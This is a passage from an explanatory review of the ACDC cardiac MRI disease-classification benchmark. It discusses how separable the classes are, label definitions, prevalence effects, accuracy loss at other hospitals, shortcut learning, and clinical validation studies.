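The classes differ widely on the measurements that define them. Ghouse and colleagues report an average ejection fraction of 60% in normal hearts, 31% after infarction and 18% in dilated cardiomyopathy, with standard deviations of 5 to 8 points. In the class with abnormal right ventricles, the right ventricle holds on average twice as much as the left, compared with 1.17 times as much in normal hearts. Their table lists 30 patients per class, but the figures probably describe the training set, because another research group reports identical average volumes for the 20 training patients in each of two classes.

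Infarction and dilated cardiomyopathy are the closest pair of diseases in ACDC. Their left ventricles hold 172 mL and 285 mL on average, with standard deviations of 43 and 48 mL. If the volumes were normally distributed, a single cut-off at about 225 mL would misclassify 11% of these patients, and a cut-off on ejection fraction would misclassify about 20%. Every first-stage mistake in Huang's and Tsai's programs involved this pair, but only two of the five training mistakes in Zheng's 2018 classifier did. This is also the only pair of diseases that the organisers' rules separate by how evenly the heart wall moves.

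In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Contribution of Learned Myocardial Motion Beyond Volumetric Indices*, Mo and colleagues tested how well a small neural network could score on ACDC from eight numbers per patient: the left ventricle's ejection fraction and its volumes at end-diastole and end-systole, the volume of the heart muscle, the right ventricle's volume, the ratio of the two ventricles, height and weight. They used five-fold cross-validation on the training patients to compare this network with others that also learned from the heart's motion.

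| Inputs | Three classes | Four classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight measurements only | 96.0% | 92.5% | 88.4% |
| Learned motion only | 73.9% to 88.9% | 50.0% to 61.2% | 38.3% to 50.3% |
| Both, trained together | 89.4% to 91.7% | 82.5% to 85.0% | 75.0% to 81.7% |
| Both, trained separately and averaged | 93.9% to 95.0% | 87.9% to 91.7% | 83.3% to 86.0% |

The three classes are normal, dilated and hypertrophic hearts, and the four classes are the diseases, without the normal group. No configuration with learned motion beat the eight measurements alone, even though the way Mo and colleagues stopped training probably favoured the motion models.

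When Mo and colleagues removed the ejection fraction and the end-systolic volume, accuracy on four classes fell from 92.9% to 87.5% (averages over three of their random seeds). Averaging in the predictions of a motion model that had followed the heart through its contraction did not restore the accuracy. They also found that their measurements of how much each part of the heart wall stretches correlate with ejection fraction, by up to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

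The motion models may have been poor. In 52 of the 100 image sequences, the images stopped one frame before end-systole, and Mo and colleagues did not check the learned motion directly. A better model might still help to separate infarction from dilated cardiomyopathy. On that pair, adding wall-stretch measurements led to one more correct classification among 40 patients, and the interval for the gain runs from 0 to 7.5 points. Motion also added little in a larger group outside ACDC. In *Deep-Learning-Based Disease Classification in Patients Undergoing Cine Cardiac MRI* (2024), which Mo and colleagues cite, Jacob and colleagues added stretch measurements for 1,337 patients and improved most scores by only 0.001 to 0.03.

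The eight measurements leave out wall thickness, which appears in the definitions of three classes. This may partly explain why they reach only 88.4% on all five classes. Zheng's 2018 model reached 95% on the same patients using maximum wall thickness, two measures of uneven motion, and six volumes and ratios. The near-perfect programs score higher partly because they use more of the quantities in the organisers' definitions.

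In *Glass-box agentic-style workflow for multiclass cine cardiac magnetic resonance imaging classification* (2026), radiologists at two Istanbul hospitals gave a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 17 measurements per patient as text and no images. The model had no extra training for the task. The radiologists wrote its instructions using 20 of the training patients and tested them on the other 80. With only its general knowledge, the model classified 56% to 60% of the patients correctly. With a strict sequence of rules and cut-offs, it classified 74 of the 80 correctly (92.5%).

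A random forest trained on the 20 patients classified 75 of the other 80 correctly (93.8%), so four examples of each class were enough once it had good measurements. But the measurements were unusually good, probably because the network that outlined the hearts had learned from these same patients. Its outlines of the right ventricle at end-diastole overlapped with the experts' by 0.984, compared with 0.946 for the best competition entry on the hidden patients and 0.957 between two sets of outlines that one expert drew of the same hearts a month apart.

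Programs that don't calculate measurements do much worse. Ghouse and colleagues trained one network to outline the heart and diagnose disease directly from the image, and they report an overall accuracy of 81.6% on the test set. But they calculated an accuracy for each class separately, as a yes-or-no question, and averaged the five. A program that always answered "no" would score 80%, because each class contains only 10 of the 50 patients. Their network correctly identified 30%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 70% of the patients in the five classes, which amounts to 27 correct diagnoses out of 50, or 54%.

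### Measurements taken from expert outlines

Comte and colleagues used the experts' outlines even for the test patients, so their classifier started with the reference values of the quantities that separate the classes. A hospital's new patients have no such outlines, so staff or a segmentation network would have to draw them, and any errors would carry over into the volumes.

Outlining errors on ACDC are small compared with the differences between classes. Bernard and colleagues had two experts independently outline the 50 test patients again, and their measurements of the left ventricle's volume differed by about 10 mL on average. The best automatic method in the outlining contest, by Isensee and colleagues, differed from the reference by 5.1 mL. Both errors are much smaller than the 113 mL gap between the average dilated heart (285 mL) and the average infarcted one (172 mL). Khened and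 colleagues and Huang and colleagues also reached 100% accuracy with automatic outlines, so a perfect score on these patients doesn't require expert outlines.

It is harder to know whether Comte's classifier would keep its score with automatic outlines. Comte and colleagues used expert volumes both to search for its 22 features and to train it, and removing just one feature usually led to one or more errors on the test set. They could find out on ACDC by replacing the test patients' expert outlines with a segmentation network's and leaving the classifier unchanged.

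### Clear-cut patients and borderline ones

The spectrum effect is the change in a test's accuracy when it is used on the mixed and borderline cases of ordinary practice instead of clear-cut ones. ACDC's organisers deliberately removed borderline cases, so their test set cannot show how large the effect would be.

In the competition, Khened's automatic measurements of the left ejection fraction differed from the reference with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. As a rough calculation, suppose a program with errors of this size separates infarction from normal at 46.7%, the cut-off that Zheng's 2018 model learned. The average ejection fraction for infarction, 31%, is more than four standard deviations below the cut-off, and the average for normal hearts is about four above it, so the program will almost never put a patient with either value on the wrong side. But a patient whose true ejection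 fraction is 45% is only half a standard deviation from the cut-off and will land on the wrong side about 31% of the time. If one patient in five at a clinic were this close to the cut-off and the program were right for 98% of the others, its accuracy would be 92%.

Zheng, Delingette and colleagues (2020), in *Pathological Cluster Identification by Unsupervised Analysis in 3,822 UK Biobank Cardiac MRIs*, saw the effect in volunteers from the UK Biobank health study. They measured the hearts of 3,822 volunteers and used a program to group similar hearts without using diagnoses. Two small groups stood out, one of 11 people with very large right ventricles and the other of four people with enlarged, weak left ventricles. The researchers then ran their ACDC-trained classifier on both groups.

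The classifier labelled all four enlarged left ventricles as dilated. These hearts had ejection fractions below 30%, much like ACDC's dilated hearts. It labelled seven of the 11 large right ventricles as abnormal and the other four as normal, although those four had volumes of 133 to 151 mL/m², well above ACDC's cut-off. The researchers suggest that this was partly because the classifier learned to rely on right ejection fraction, which is well below 50% in most ACDC patients with an abnormal right ventricle. These four people had right ejection fractions between 52% and 65%.

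Eleven people are too few to give a reliable rate, since the exact 95% confidence interval for seven out of 11 runs from 31% to 89%. The study had no doctor's diagnosis for these people, only measurements that met ACDC's definition. Some of the other four may have been healthy, because endurance sport can enlarge the right ventricle without weakening it. In that case the classifier's answer was medically correct but would have counted as an error on ACDC.

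### How common the disease is

In ACDC four patients in five have a heart disease, and each disease is as common as a normal heart. These proportions affect how often a positive result is right. Two properties of a test matter here: its sensitivity, the share of sick people it identifies as sick, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it identifies as healthy. Take a program with 95% for both and 1,000 patients:

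| Share who are sick | Sick patients it flags | Healthy patients it flags | How often a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in ACDC | 760 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 99% |
| 20% | 190 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 83% |
| 2% | 19 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 28% |

The program is equally good in all three rows. In the last row, most of the people it flags are healthy because healthy people far outnumber ill ones. Zheng and colleagues quote British Heart Foundation statistics that about 1.5% of people in the UK have had a heart attack and 1.4% have heart failure. People whom doctors refer for a heart MRI are much more likely to be ill than the general population, so a hospital's figure would usually fall somewhere between the rows. The 2% row is closer to what would happen if healthy volunteers had a heart scan as a check-up.

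A perfect score on ACDC is weak evidence about the last column because the test set has only ten normal hearts. Even if a model classifies all ten correctly, the 95% interval for its specificity extends down to 69%. At 2% prevalence and with perfect sensitivity, the score is therefore consistent with a positive result being right only 6% of the time, if specificity is 69%, or every time, if specificity is perfect.

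The equal classes also affect the program's probabilities. A classifier trained on equal numbers of infarcted and normal hearts gave the man with an ejection fraction of 45% a 57% probability of infarction, or odds of about 1.3 to 1. At a clinic where normal hearts are ten times as common as infarcted ones, the odds fall to 0.13 to 1 and the probability to about 12%. The best answer for the same measurement therefore changes from infarction to normal.

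### What the task leaves out

ACDC has no class for amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart muscle and thickens it. *Enhancing cardiac amyloidosis and hypertrophic cardiomyopathy differentiation using radiomics-based machine learning* (2025) describes amyloidosis as hard to tell from hypertrophic cardiomyopathy on MRI and warns that a late diagnosis can worsen the outlook. If a patient's amyloid heart still pumps well and has a wall thicker than 15 mm, it meets ACDC's definition of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, and a program that follows the definition will give that diagnosis. ACDC also has no class for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, or for hypertensive heart disease, athlete's heart and non-compaction (a spongy inner wall), which *PathCo-LatticE* (2025) lists among the conditions in the M&Ms dataset.

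Each ACDC patient has exactly one label. Under the tie-breaking rules, someone with an old infarction and a thickened wall gets the infarction label, and someone with two enlarged ventricles gets the dilated cardiomyopathy label. A doctor would report both findings in each case. Zheng and colleagues found four enlarged left ventricles in the UK Biobank. In one, part of the wall moved the wrong way during contraction, and another moved in an uncoordinated way that suggested a fault in the heart's electrical system. They thought these cases might also be related to infarction.

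ACDC contains only cine images. To confirm an old infarction, cardiologists usually take further images after injecting a contrast agent that collects in scarred muscle, a technique called late gadolinium enhancement. The Dijon doctors who wrote the reports may well have had such images, so some ACDC labels may depend on evidence that the programs never receive. A program can only infer the scar from how the wall moves and how thick it is. Newer systems use more of the examination. *BAAI Cardiac Agent* (2026) combines cine and scar images and includes myocarditis among its diagnoses, and *Development of an automated, reliable, and clinically meaningful artificial intelligence (AI) tool* (2026) uses several kinds of MRI with labels from hospital reports.

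A program also cannot answer "unsure". One that gave no diagnosis for the four hardest test patients and got the other 46 right would score 92%, the same as a program that misdiagnosed all four. In a hospital, the first program would have sent those four patients to a doctor. The information needed to identify such patients is often available. *Automatic Segmentation and Disease Classification Using Cardiac Cine MR Images* (2017), a competition paper, describes a dilated heart that a random forest classified as infarcted with a probability of only 45%, against 25% for the correct class. Wolterink and colleagues could identify several such patients from the spread of the probabilities alone, but ACDC's accuracy does not depend on these probabilities.

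### The case for clear definitions

ACDC's labels arguably make a fair test. If the diagnoses depended on one doctor's impression, a program could lose points for disagreeing with a doctor who was wrong, and nobody could tell. Because the cut-offs are published, anyone can check a disputed diagnosis by measurement and calculation, as Zheng and colleagues did with their five errors in 2018. Leaving out ambiguous patients also keeps the scores from depending on cases where experts would disagree.

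Automatic measurement is also useful in its own right. Bernard and colleagues write that doctors still drew the outlines partly by hand, which was slow and prone to differences between observers. They expected automatic analysis to let patients get their results before leaving the radiology department, with the measurements already filled in on the report. The best automatic volumes in the competition were closer to the reference than the two experts' volumes were to each other, although the experts had produced the reference together. A doctor can also check a measurement against the image, which is harder to do with a diagnosis.

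This is a good argument for ACDC as a test of measurement, but the diagnosis score tests measurement only crudely. It records only whether a program put each patient on the right side of the cut-offs, and the organisers had removed the patients for whom a small error would matter. ACDC's other scores compare each program's volumes and ejection fractions directly with the experts' values. In the 2017 competition, Isensee's entry diagnosed two fewer patients correctly than Khened's, even though it measured ejection fraction more accurately, with average errors of 2.1 against 2.5 points for the left ventricle and 4.7 against 5.3 for the right.

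## Does the accuracy carry over to other scanners and hospitals?

All ACDC images come from two Siemens scanners at one hospital in Dijon, so a score on the 50 test patients cannot show how a model would perform elsewhere. A difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. Researchers measure its effect by external validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data.

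In heart MRI, networks that outline the heart can lose little accuracy at a new hospital if their developers prepare them for it, but diagnostic classifiers have done much worse. In a direct test, the accuracy of a classifier trained on ACDC fell from about 96% to 63% on patients from elsewhere.

### What changes between hospitals

Scanners from different manufacturers produce images with different contrast, noise and resolution. Image quality also varies with magnet strength: Chen, Bai and colleagues (2020) note in *Improving the Generalizability of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Segmentation on CMR Images* that 1.5-tesla images are more likely to have weak contrast, while 3-tesla images can have more severe artefacts.

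Pixel width ranged from 0.78 to 2.3 mm in the scans from six British hospitals that Chen and colleagues used. A ventricle 50 mm across would span 64 of the smallest pixels but only 22 of the largest. A network trained on only one pixel size may perform badly on others. Slice thickness also varied, from 5 to 10 mm in both ACDC and the British collection, but this made no significant difference to Chen's network, which outlines one slice at a time.

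Some patients need a different kind of scan. *Reverse Imaging for Wide-spectrum Generalization of Cardiac MRI Segmentation* (2025) tests ACDC-trained networks on cine images of 25 people with implanted devices. For nine of them, the scanner used a different sequence of magnetic pulses from ACDC's, and the image contrast across the whole group differs strongly from ACDC's.

Reference outlines also vary with who draws them. Chen and colleagues used three datasets, each outlined by a different group of experts under its own protocol, and found that the groups differed markedly in how they treated the right ventricle and the heart muscle near the valves. A program can therefore score lower at a new hospital because it learned another hospital's outlining conventions.

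Finally, the patients differ from those in ACDC. The 599 patients from the British hospitals were awaiting surgery for a narrowed aortic valve, and some also had other heart diseases. ACDC has five classes of equal size and excludes borderline cases.

### From an outline to a diagnosis

Researchers usually measure how well a program's outline matches an expert's with the Dice score, which is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap.

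The Dice score limits the error in volume but doesn't determine it. The volume can be exactly right if outward and inward errors cancel. But if the network's whole outline lies inside the expert's, a Dice score of *d* means that the network measures only *d* ÷ (2 − *d*) of the true volume, which is 89% at a score of 0.94, 82% at 0.90 and 60% at 0.75.

The ejection fraction is a ratio, so errors that affect both frames alike partly cancel. Suppose a network draws the inner edge of the left ventricle 1 mm too far inward everywhere, and the cavity's radius is 25 mm when full and 19 mm after contracting. The measured volume of the full ventricle is 8% too small, but the ejection fraction only rises from 42.2% to 43.8%. The same error matters more for classes that depend on volume or thickness. A ventricle of 108 mL/m² would measure 99.5, just under ACDC's limit for dilated cardiomyopathy. A wall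 14.5 mm thick would measure 15.5 mm and exceed the cut-off for a thickened heart.

An error in only one frame distorts the ejection fraction more. Take the man from the previous section with an ejection fraction of 45% (170 mL when full, 93.5 mL after contracting), whom Zheng's 2018 classifier labels as infarcted. Experts often differ over the slice nearest the valves, so staff at another hospital might leave it out at end-systole without being careless. If that slice has an area of 10 cm² and a thickness of 8 mm, leaving it out removes 8 mL. The volume after contracting falls to 85.5 mL, the ejection fraction rises to 49.7%, and the same classifier labels him normal.

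*A versatile foundation model for cine cardiac magnetic resonance image analysis tasks* gives errors for one system, CineMA. Its error in left ventricular ejection fraction averaged 3.3 percentage points on held-out patients from ACDC and two multi-hospital collections that also supplied its training data. The error averaged 4.8 points on two collections it had not trained on, where people had much higher ejection fractions on average.

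With that increase, patients further from the cut-off are misclassified more often. If the errors follow a bell curve, a patient with a true ejection fraction of 37% would be measured on the wrong side of Zheng's 46.7% cut-off about 1% of the time with the smaller error and about 5% of the time with the larger one.

### An ACDC classifier on 141 other patients

M&Ms (multi-centre, multi-vendor and multi-disease) is a public heart MRI dataset. It covers 375 people from six centres in Spain, Canada and Germany, with scanners from Siemens, Philips, GE and Canon, according to *Balancing Fidelity, Utility, and Privacy in Synthetic Cardiac MRI Generation* (2026). Its organisers built it for an outlining competition designed to test distribution shift. According to *Domain-Adversarial Learning for Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor, and Multi-Disease Cardiac MR Image Segmentation* (2020), a competition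 entry, entrants trained on 150 outlined patients from two manufacturers and 25 without outlines from a third, then were tested on 160 patients, 40 from each of the four manufacturers. Entrants could use the test set only once, which ruled out the reuse possible with ACDC.

In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Contribution of Learned Myocardial Motion Beyond Volumetric Indices*, Mo and colleagues tested diagnosis on part of M&Ms. ACDC and M&Ms share three classes: normal, dilated and hypertrophic hearts. The researchers trained classifiers on the 60 ACDC training patients in those classes, using five-fold cross-validation, then combined the five models' predictions to diagnose 141 M&Ms patients without retraining. Of these, 54 had dilated cardiomyopathy, 49 had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and 38 had normal hearts. Siemens machines scanned 67 of them, and Philips machines scanned 74.

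The M&Ms columns in the table show balanced accuracy, for which guessing would give 33%.

| Classifier | ACDC, cross-validated | M&Ms, all 141 | Siemens | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on clinical measurements | 96.3% | 63.0% | 78.9% | 46.0% |
| Small neural network on eight measurements | 96.0% | 51.4% | 63.0% | 41.1% |
| Motion and measurements, adjusted for timing in the heartbeat | 90.0% | 65.5% | 80.7% | 48.7% |
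| Motion alone | 76.1% | 60.6% | 65.8% | 50.8% |

The logistic regression's accuracy fell 33 points to 63%, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 71%. Even the top of that range is far below its ACDC score, and on the Philips patients it did only 13 points better than guessing.

ACDC also exaggerated the difference between classifiers. Logistic regression was 20 points more accurate than the motion-only model on ACDC, but only about two points more accurate at the other hospitals in M&Ms.

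The gap between 78.9% and 46.0% can't be attributed to the scanners because, as Mo and colleagues warn, the Siemens and Philips patients came from different hospitals and had different proportions of each disease. Balanced accuracy also gives each class equal weight however few patients it has. If one group contained only a handful of normal hearts, two or three wrong answers would lower that group's score by many points. The paper doesn't break down the classes by vendor.

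Missing data also affected the results. Height was missing for 81 of the 141 patients, and the researchers recorded it as zero. The neural network, which used all eight measurements, fell to 51.4%, probably in part because a height of zero is unlike anything in its training data. The researchers dropped height and weight from the logistic regression on M&Ms, but its 96.3% on ACDC came from the version with all eight measurements. The paper has no ACDC score for the reduced version, so part of the 33-point fall may come from losing those two inputs.

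Poor automatic outlining is an unlikely explanation, because Mo and colleagues describe no outlining network and apparently calculated the measurements from the experts' own outlines. Differences in how the experts drew those outlines could still matter. The measurements include the volume of the heart muscle but not the thickness of its wall, and a normal heart and a thickened one that both pump well differ mainly in their muscle. If the M&Ms experts outlined the muscle more or less generously than the Dijon experts, a dividing line learned on ACDC would be in the wrong place for M&Ms. The choice of patients may explain more, since ACDC's organisers kept only those with clear-cut measurements and the M&Ms hospitals had no reason to do the same.

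These classifiers are simpler than the programs that scored 100% on ACDC, so the accuracy of those programs may not fall by the same amount. But those programs rely on much the same measurements, and the causes of the fall would affect them too.

### Outlining survives the move better

Chen and colleagues tested outlining in the opposite direction, using ACDC as the unfamiliar hospital. They trained a network on scans of 3,975 UK Biobank volunteers, all made on one 1.5-tesla Siemens machine, and compared it with an earlier network that members of the same group had trained on the same people. The new network had a different design, and its training included steps to prepare it for unfamiliar images.

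| Tested on | Network | Left ventricle | Heart muscle | Right ventricle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 other UK Biobank volunteers | Both | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 100 ACDC patients | Earlier | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 100 ACDC patients | New | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 599 patients from six British hospitals | Earlier | 0.82 | 0.74 | not outlined |
| 599 patients from six British hospitals | New | 0.89 | 0.83 | not outlined |

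The two networks had the same Dice scores on volunteers from the scanner used for training, but their scores differed by 9 to 14 points on ACDC. A test on the original scanner, however large, would not have shown which network would do better elsewhere.

The new network did about as well on Philips images as on Siemens images, scoring 0.89 and 0.88 for the left ventricle. It also did about as well at 3 tesla as at 1.5, and its scores varied little among the six hospitals. For the comparison of magnet strengths within ACDC, Chen and colleagues left out six patients with scores below 0.50, so that comparison reflects typical results better than complete failures.

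Disease reduced the network's accuracy more than a change of scanner did. The network tended to underestimate the thickness of thick heart muscle, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the small number of sick people in the UK Biobank. On ACDC, its estimate of the muscle's mass was on average 17 g below the experts'. This error could make a hypertrophic heart look normal, and it affects patients with hypertrophy most.

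Khened and colleagues trained an outlining network on 1,352 ACDC images and tested it on LV-2011, a separate heart MRI collection. It scored 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The same design trained on 20,360 LV-2011 images scored 0.74. This result is encouraging because the ACDC network scored only 0.03 lower with a fifteenth of the training images.

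The result shows that networks trained on ACDC don't always fail elsewhere. But it covers only the muscle of the left ventricle, because LV-2011 has no outlines of the right ventricle, which is harder to draw. It also concerns outlines, not diagnoses. Khened's network had a Dice score for the muscle of about 0.89 on ACDC and 0.82 on LV-2011. Most of that drop isn't a failure to generalise, since the network trained on LV-2011 reached only 0.84 there.

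Results from 2025 are mixed. Ghouse and colleagues tested their ACDC-trained network on M&Ms without retraining and report a Dice score of 74.8%, which they interpret as evidence that it does not overfit to one scanner. With a score that low, the measured volumes could be up to 40% too small. By contrast, *PathCo-LatticE*, which was also trained only on ACDC, came within one point of a fully supervised network on M&Ms.

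### How noise changes texture measurements

Noise differs between scanners, which could change texture measurements, such as those in Cetin's radiomics entry, even when the heart and its outline stay the same.

Klaus, Laqua and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of dynamic radiomics features in cardiac MRI under noise*, tested how noise affects image features in 115 subjects: the 100 ACDC training patients, 14 healthy volunteers scanned on a Philips machine, and one simulated body. For each subject, they took one slice through the middle of the left ventricle and calculated 910 brightness and texture features of the heart muscle in every frame, which gave a curve for each feature over the heartbeat. They then added random noise at four strengths, ten times each (five for the simulated body), and recalculated every curve. To compare features, they rescaled the curves so that the cleanest one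 had a standard deviation of 1, and measured the average gap between each pair of curves.

In the simulated body, the average gap ranged from 0 to 24, and most features were below 2.5. The noisy curves followed the clean one well when the gap was below about 1, but clearly departed from it at larger gaps. The ranking of features by stability was moderately consistent across subjects, with a median rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical order.

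One group of features would be particularly misleading at a new hospital because each feature gave nearly the same curve every time at a given noise strength, but the whole curve moved when the strength changed. These features would look reliable to a hospital that repeated its own scans, but a cut-off learned there would be wrong on a noisier scanner.

Klaus and colleagues also trained a small decision tree on each feature to sort ACDC patients into the five classes, using 60 patients for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing. Among features that reached at least 33% accuracy in validation, the 15 most stable had a median test accuracy of 40%, and the 15 least stable had 23%, barely better than guessing. These figures are rough because there were only 20 test patients and each tree used a single feature.

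The noise was also artificial. Real MRI noise follows a different distribution when the signal is weak, and changing scanners alters more than noise. The study held each outline fixed, whereas in practice a noisy image also yields a worse outline. Klaus and colleagues recommend scanning the same people repeatedly as the next step and caution that their stability scores may not transfer to other hospitals.

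### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

A model can also do well on its own test set by recognising where an image came from. This is a form of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists pen marks beside skin lesions, and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. A drain is a treatment, so a model that looks for drains finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. Performance fell when the researchers removed X-rays with drains from two large public collections.

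The best-documented case comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays almost perfectly. Their positive and negative images often came from different sources, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis exactly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt such systems in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* to see what the networks had learned.

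"AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal" tested whether networks trained on one collection of chest X-rays worked on another. The first collection combined COVID-positive X-rays from journal figures and other online sources with negative X-rays from a single American hospital. The second drew both positive and negative X-rays from a single region, in repositories published by the same research team. Each network had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the collection it was trained on, but only 0.70 or 0.76 on the other collection. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance.

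DeGrave and colleagues found the same gap with simpler models, so excessive model complexity was not the cause. The gap also remained when they counted patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the image, so a difference in what the label meant was not the cause either.

They then looked for the shortcuts directly. Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the edges of the image and the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body. In one positive X-ray, they replaced the letter with one from a negative image, and the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Changes in the lungs also affected the result, but much of the networks' accuracy came from outside the lungs.

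All five ACDC classes come from one hospital, so a classifier can't tell them apart by recognising the hospital. A classifier that receives only volumes and wall thicknesses also can't use marks on the image. Networks that diagnose directly from pixels and classifiers that use texture measurements are at greater risk of learning to recognise the scanner, if the Dijon staff scanned some diseases more often on one of their two machines. Pooling ACDC with other datasets could make this worse. In M&Ms, disease and scanner vendor are somewhat correlated, so a network trained on it could learn to recognise the vendor.

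DeGrave and colleagues point out that external validation can miss shortcuts that also work at the new hospital. If COVID-19 is more common in one sex in both places, for instance, a network can gain accuracy by recognising the patient's sex.

### How often accuracy falls

Reviews of radiology AI show that algorithms usually perform worse on outside data, though large drops are less common. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed studies that had tested a diagnostic algorithm on outside data. According to Ridley's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, the review covered 83 studies with 86 algorithms. More than 80% of the algorithms did worse on the outside data, and 24% did substantially worse.

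Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, compared internal and external results in the 77 studies where this was possible. Performance fell by 6% on average, and the change ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. It fell by more than 10% in 22% of the studies, close to the 24% in the other review. These figures probably understate the typical drop, because only 31% of the studies in this review had any external validation, and a group that gets a bad external result may not publish it. The limitations of Yu and colleagues' review also include publication bias and external test sets that were mostly smaller than the internal ones.

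Some models stay accurate on external data. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* found three externally validated studies of this eye cancer, and all three reported external results similar to or better than their internal ones. In one, the AUC rose from 0.864 internally to 0.931 externally, which may reflect a difference between the two groups of patients. Yu and colleagues' review advises caution when external scores are higher than internal ones, because data leakage or an unrepresentative test set can produce this pattern.

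The type of error matters as much as average accuracy. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* examined six recent models, all of which did worse on independent data, often with the largest drops in specificity. One, a bone fracture classifier trained on younger patients, wrongly flagged many more people in an older group. For heart MRI, a loss of specificity at other hospitals would be hard to foresee from ACDC, which has only ten normal test patients.

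### Reducing the loss

Simple image preparation can recover much of the accuracy in outlining. Chen and colleagues rescaled every image to the same pixel size before passing it to the network, and randomly flipped, rotated, enlarged and shrank the training images (data augmentation). To measure each step's contribution, they retrained the network leaving out one step at a time, with shorter training runs than for their main results. The table gives Dice scores for the right ventricle.

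| Step left out | UK Biobank volunteers | ACDC patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.878 | 0.750 |
| Rescaling to one pixel size | 0.864 | 0.575 |
| Random enlarging and shrinking | 0.876 | 0.596 |
| Random flips | 0.881 | 0.681 |
| Random rotation | 0.878 | 0.722 |

Rescaling and random changes of size each raised the network's score by 15 to 18 points on ACDC, but by about one point or less on the volunteers. Leaving out the flips made the network slightly better on the scanner it was trained on and seven points worse on ACDC. A group that tuned its training only on data from one hospital might well have dropped the flips.

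More varied training data also help, and PathCo-LatticE generates some from a few real ACDC patients at known stages of a disease. It trains networks to turn one stage into the next, for example by gradually thickening the heart wall, then creates artificial patients at stages in between, with outlines. With seven real patients, it beat four other methods designed for small datasets by 4.2 to 11 Dice points on M&Ms. It needed 19 real patients to come within a point of full supervision.

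CineMA was instead trained on real images. It first learned to fill in missing parts of 15 million heart images from 74,916 UK Biobank participants, without any outlines, and was then trained on outlined scans from ACDC and the multi-hospital collections. On unfamiliar collections, its average error in ejection fraction was 4.8 points, compared with 6.9 in earlier work by another group. When the same person had two scans, usually within a week, CineMA's two ejection fractions typically varied by 8.5% of their value, compared with 12.0% for a conventional network without the preliminary training.

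A hospital can also adjust a model using its own patients' data. In Khened's experiment, training on 20,360 local images instead of ACDC improved overlap by only three points. Local data may help diagnosis more, but Mo and colleagues did not retrain their classifiers on M&Ms patients, so their results don't show how much of the lost 33 points retraining would restore.

Training on local data doesn't guarantee good diagnosis either. CineMA was trained separately on ACDC, M&Ms and M&Ms2 to diagnose disease directly from images. With all the diseases merged into one category, it identified 90% of the sick patients but only 60% of the healthy ones. A conventional network without the preliminary training identified 87% of the sick patients and 32% of the healthy ones.

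## What changes between a test set and use in a clinic?

Researchers who build a test set pick patients with complete images, settle each diagnosis and leave out anyone whose illness is not on their list, whereas a clinic has to take whoever comes. Classifiers trained on ACDC lost about 33 points of accuracy on the M&Ms patients, and even those patients came with expert outlines and a diagnosis from a short list. Several groups have since tested heart MRI programs on patients from hospital archives, which is closer to ordinary practice, and some hospitals have described what happened when they put other imaging systems into daily use.

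### Heart MRI diagnosis on hospital patients

In *Development of an automated, reliable, and clinically meaningful artificial intelligence (AI) tool* (July 2026), Amirrajab, Vehof and colleagues started with about 8,000 examinations at University Hospital Münster. Three language models classified each written report as one of 38 conditions, and an examination got a label if at least two models chose the same condition. The researchers then kept only normal hearts and the four most common diseases: hypertrophic, dilated and ischaemic cardiomyopathy, and amyloidosis. Ischaemic cardiomyopathy is weakness of the heart muscle caused by poor blood supply, often after an infarction, so it is the closest match to ACDC's infarction class.

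The program was developed on 988 patients and tested on 1,067 others, whose labels a cardiologist had checked and corrected. About 60% of the test patients had normal hearts, compared with 20% in ACDC. The program averages the probabilities from nine networks. Some of these networks use late gadolinium images, which show scars.

For *BAAI Cardiac Agent* (April 2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues collected data from 2,134 patients at a Beijing heart hospital and 279 at a hospital in Henan province. Their program diagnoses in two stages. The first uses cine images to sort patients into normal hearts, ischaemic heart disease and non-ischaemic cardiomyopathy, which is heart muscle disease not caused by poor blood supply. The second adds scar images to divide the non-ischaemic group into five diseases. They tested both stages on Beijing patients held back from training and on the Henan patients.

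*Deep-Learning-Based Disease Classification in Patients Undergoing Cine Cardiac MRI* describes a program that measures the heart's size, function and wall stretch from cine images. Jacob and colleagues scored it by tenfold cross-validation on 1,337 people whose diagnoses two experienced readers had agreed on.

The table shows AUCs, with 95% intervals where the researchers give them.

| Class | Münster | Jacob and colleagues | Beijing | Henan |
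|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.872 (0.852–0.894) | 0.952 | 0.980 (0.956–0.995) | 0.933 (0.903–0.960) |
| Hypertrophic | 0.959 (0.936–0.978) | 0.908 | 0.975 (0.948–0.992) | 0.907 (0.850–0.953) |
| Dilated | 0.848 (0.808–0.885) | 0.881 | 0.971 (0.945–0.991) | 0.867 (0.809–0.921) |
| Ischaemic | 0.840 (0.809–0.868) | 0.856 | 0.938 (0.913–0.960) | 0.827 (0.767–0.885) |
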